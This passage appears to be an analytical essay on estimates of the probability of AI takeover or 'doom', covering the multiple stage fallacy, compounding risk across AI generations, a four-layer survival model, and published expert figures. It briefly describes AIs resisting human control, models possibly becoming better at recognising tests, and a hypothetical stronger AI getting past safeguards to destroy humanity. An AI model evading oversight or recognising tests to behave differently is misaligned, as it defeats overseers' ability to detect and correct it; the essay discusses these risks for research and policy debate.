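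Harms objects that some of this optimism is irrelevant, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies *if* somebody builds a superintelligence. The chance that nobody builds one is therefore no evidence against them, and the same seems true of the chance that people shut the AIs down and ban them. Without those two steps, the chain gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2 percent. Harms is right that this is the fairer comparison, but 7.2 percent is still far from certainty, and nearly all the remaining gap is about alignment.

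### Multiplying the steps

If a disaster requires five steps and each has a 90 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the disaster has a 59 percent chance. If each step has a 99 percent chance, the total is 95 percent. For the total to reach 99.5 percent, each step needs a chance of about 99.9 percent.

Yudkowsky calls the error in such calculations the "multiple stage fallacy". People may not revise their later estimates enough after imagining that the early steps have happened, and they may overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to give every step a middling probability, so a long enough list makes almost anything look unlikely. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he explicitly assumed the earlier steps at each stage, but Harms doesn't think he adjusted his figures enough.

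Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that we live in a world where AI is hard to control, and each of the five steps towards disaster has a 98 percent chance. Otherwise control is easier, and each step has a 60 percent chance. The average for one step is 79 percent, and five of those multiplied together give 31 percent. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.98⁵ + 0.5 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 49 percent.

The first sum is too low because each step that goes wrong is evidence that we live in the harder world, which makes the next step more likely to go wrong too. Correlation can therefore raise the total a lot, but in this example the total is still not close to certainty.

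Other routes also raise the total probability of catastrophe. Harms mentions people misusing an obedient AI, a single rogue AI holding humanity hostage when most others are aligned, and people gradually losing out to machines. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another, in which smaller harms from AI weaken economic and political structures until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. If four independent routes each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 34 percent. But misuse and collapse aren't takeovers by AI, so a total that includes them covers more than the chance of a takeover.

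Harms also uses the method to make survival look unlikely. If people have a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, they have only a 37 percent chance of surviving all hundred. He means this as a joke about careless estimates. The result depends on the risk staying the same every year, but anyone who had lived safely alongside superintelligence until 2093 would have good reason to expect to survive 2094.

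### Danger against learning

When capability grows gradually, people face a series of AIs, each with some chance of taking over. If *r*₁ is the risk from the first generation, *r*₂ the risk from the next if the first does not take over, and so on, the total over *n* generations is

1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ).

Suppose the first generation carries a 5 percent risk.

| What happens to the risk in each new generation | Total after five | Total after ten | Total in the long run |
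|---|---|---|---|
| It halves | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| It falls by a tenth | 19% | 28% | 40% |
| It stays at 5% | 23% | 40% | 100% |
| It doubles until it reaches 80%, then stays there | 92% | Over 99% | 100% |

The starting risk is the same in every row, so the totals differ only because the risk changes at different rates. That rate depends on how much more likely each generation is to succeed at a takeover and how much less likely it is to have bad goals. If each generation is three times as likely as the last to succeed, and better alignment halves the chance of bad goals, the risk grows by half each time. The total risk over eight generations is then about 98 percent. If each generation is twice as likely to succeed, and alignment cuts the chance of bad goals to a third, the risk falls by a third each time and the total never exceeds about 14 percent.

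Near certainty therefore requires danger to grow faster than people learn. A jump could make that happen, but so could very fast gradual growth.

Nobody has measured either rate. Newer models behaved better in Anthropic's replay of the Mythos 5 incident, which looks like fast learning, but if they had only become better at recognising tests, the risk may not have fallen.

### Four ways to survive

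Most estimates list what has to go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what could save us. They describe four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** building extremely powerful AI turns out to be too hard. The rapid progress and huge investment of recent years count against this.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans it. Each company and country would have to give up the rewards of racing ahead.
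- **Alignment:** powerful AIs exist but have no wish to destroy us. They would still compete with people for resources and might resist human control.
- **Oversight:** some AIs do want to destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable them. This has to keep working for as long as such AIs exist.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. To estimate this chance, Cappelen and colleagues multiply together each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. They do this for several imaginary people, who assign each layer the chances of success shown below.

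| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Fan of alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Fan of a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The table mainly shows how quickly disagreements about each layer compound, and none of its figures is a measurement. The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of success and gets a chance of doom 6,561 times lower. Even the pessimist, who expects every layer to fail, puts the chance of doom well below 99.5 percent.

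Cappelen and colleagues think the chance of doom is at least 5 percent. Someone who sees an 80 percent chance that at least one of the two plateaus prevents doom still has to give alignment and oversight a combined 75 percent chance of preventing it if neither plateau does, to get the total down to 5 percent. Cappelen and colleagues consider the difficulties with each layer too serious for the strong optimist's confidence.

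But the total also depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If the moderate optimist split alignment into three methods and gave each a 50 percent chance, the chance of doom would fall from 6 to 1.6 percent even though nothing in the world had changed. This is the multiple stage fallacy again. The layers can also interfere with one another, since successful oversight can make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful AI, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same safeguards and destroys humanity.

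Cappelen and colleagues' "doom" also differs from takeover. It covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They would count it as survival if AIs ran the world's governments but left people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

Cappelen and colleagues are also estimating the risk over a few thousand years, which they stress when answering their critics. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 95 percent over 3,000 years. They expect safety to be ahead of danger most of the time, but think new abilities will occasionally get ahead of safety, and that enough of these dangerous periods would eventually destroy us. That could make doom very likely with no sudden jump in capability, but it would be a different claim from that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the first superintelligence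 to be enough to destroy us.

### What the published figures measure

The highest well-known figure is Yudkowsky's. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose writes in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him. This is hard to take literally, because it leaves at most a 0.5 percent chance of dying from anything else. An American man of 40 has about a 0.25 percent chance of dying in a given year, so ordinary causes would use that up in about two years, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive. Later in the profile, he complains about people trading probabilities of doom and tells them to "Stop making up these numbers."

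The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports the personal estimate of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He gave it in September, while judging current models to be low-risk. Buck Shlegeris gave his estimate in the discussion under MIRI's *The Problem*. Bentham's Bulldog cites the 2023 median for AI experts and says that superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, usually give estimates below 1 percent. But he adds that superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, and that some groups give nearly 28 percent.

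| Who | Figure | The chance of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI killing one particular journalist |
| Shlegeris | About 35% | AI takeover |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Roose | 5–10% | An AI catastrophe |
| MacAskill | 1–10% | Existential catastrophe from AI, depending on the exact definition |
| The median AI expert in 2023 | About 5% | Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
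| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | Misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone |

These people can't be ranked by how worried they are, because their figures measure different things. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within ten years, so his figure for takeover at any time could be much higher. One participant in another online discussion puts the chance of takeover at about 45 percent and the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 30 percent, so the chance of extinction through takeover is about 14 percent. The figures also depend on guesses about what people will do. Another participant gives a 15 percent chance that humans will build AI that takes over, but 50 percent if nobody tried to prevent it.

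Shlegeris addresses gradual growth most directly. He thinks takeover looks about three times less likely if people have three years with roughly human-level AIs before the AIs are obviously superintelligent. Starting from near certainty, that would leave about 33 percent, close to his own estimate. On his view, gradual growth is much less dangerous than a sudden jump, but still extremely dangerous.

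Most of these people think takeover is a serious possibility but don't accept that it is almost certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* also calls takeover plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98 percent likely. Kraus calls the 99.5 percent figure premature but also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

Harms defends Yudkowsky and Soares by separating their confidence from the case in their book. He says that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as they are is probably making a mistake, because Yudkowsky and Soares base their pessimism on many years of looking for solutions and finding none. Their failure is real but limited evidence. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be manageable or extremely hard, and that if it were manageable, they would have had a 60 percent chance of finding a solution by now. Their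 failure then raises the chance that it is extremely hard from 50 to 71 percent. It would raise that chance close to 100 percent only if they had been almost certain to find a solution to a manageable problem.

### Where the two sides part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. About 40 percent of these were about what causes what, 26 percent were forecasts, 19 percent were about present facts and 11 percent were about values. The guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give on a podcast may not be why they hold their views. But an earlier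 project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, found the same pattern and little convergence between the two sides.

In one comparison, Koçak and colleagues examine the views of Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. Their root disagreements are about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether many good AIs could make failures recoverable, and whether the old pattern of inventing countermeasures applies when a failure can't be undone. Koçak and colleagues find four more disagreements that would disappear if the two men settled the question about gradual growth.

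That question is about the two rates in the repeated-risk calculation. LeCun expects learning to keep up with danger. Yampolskiy doesn't, and he also argues that guaranteed safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more. Even if LeCun is right that growth will be gradual, he still has to show that the risk falls fast enough to keep the total risk small.

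### What a small figure justifies

Bentham's Bulldog estimates the risk at 2.6 percent, which he calls insane, and wants the world to do far more to prevent a catastrophe. Even a small reduction in risk can justify a delay. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year takes one good year from people who otherwise have 100 good years ahead. The delay is worth it if it reduces the chance of losing all 100 by more than one percentage point. If they have 1,000 good years ahead, the reduction only has to exceed a tenth of a point. This calculation leaves out people who die during the delay whom better medicine might have saved, so the real threshold is somewhat higher.

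*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a much more detailed model. It examines how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction, given that AI could also make everyone enormously rich. A planner with realistic aversion to risk pays a great deal even when the risk is low, and may prefer not to build the AI at all if the risk can't be brought to zero. The result changes only if extra wealth can keep improving people's lives without limit, because a rich enough future can then outweigh the danger. Even then, the planner pays a lot for safety.

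The size of the risk still affects which precautions are worth taking. A precaution has to prevent about one in 35 takeovers to lower a 35 percent risk by one percentage point, but more than a third of them to lower a 2.6 percent risk by the same amount. A very expensive precaution is therefore harder to justify at the lower figure unless it works extremely well.

If takeover is nearly certain, by contrast, modest improvements in security or monitoring may look pointless, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt. MacAskill worries that people who hear this will decide that a ban is impossible and give up. He once tried to persuade a donor to start funding AI safety. The donor took the risk of takeover seriously and could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety, but he thought the term meant stopping AI development, considered that hopeless, and was annoyed to hear about it.
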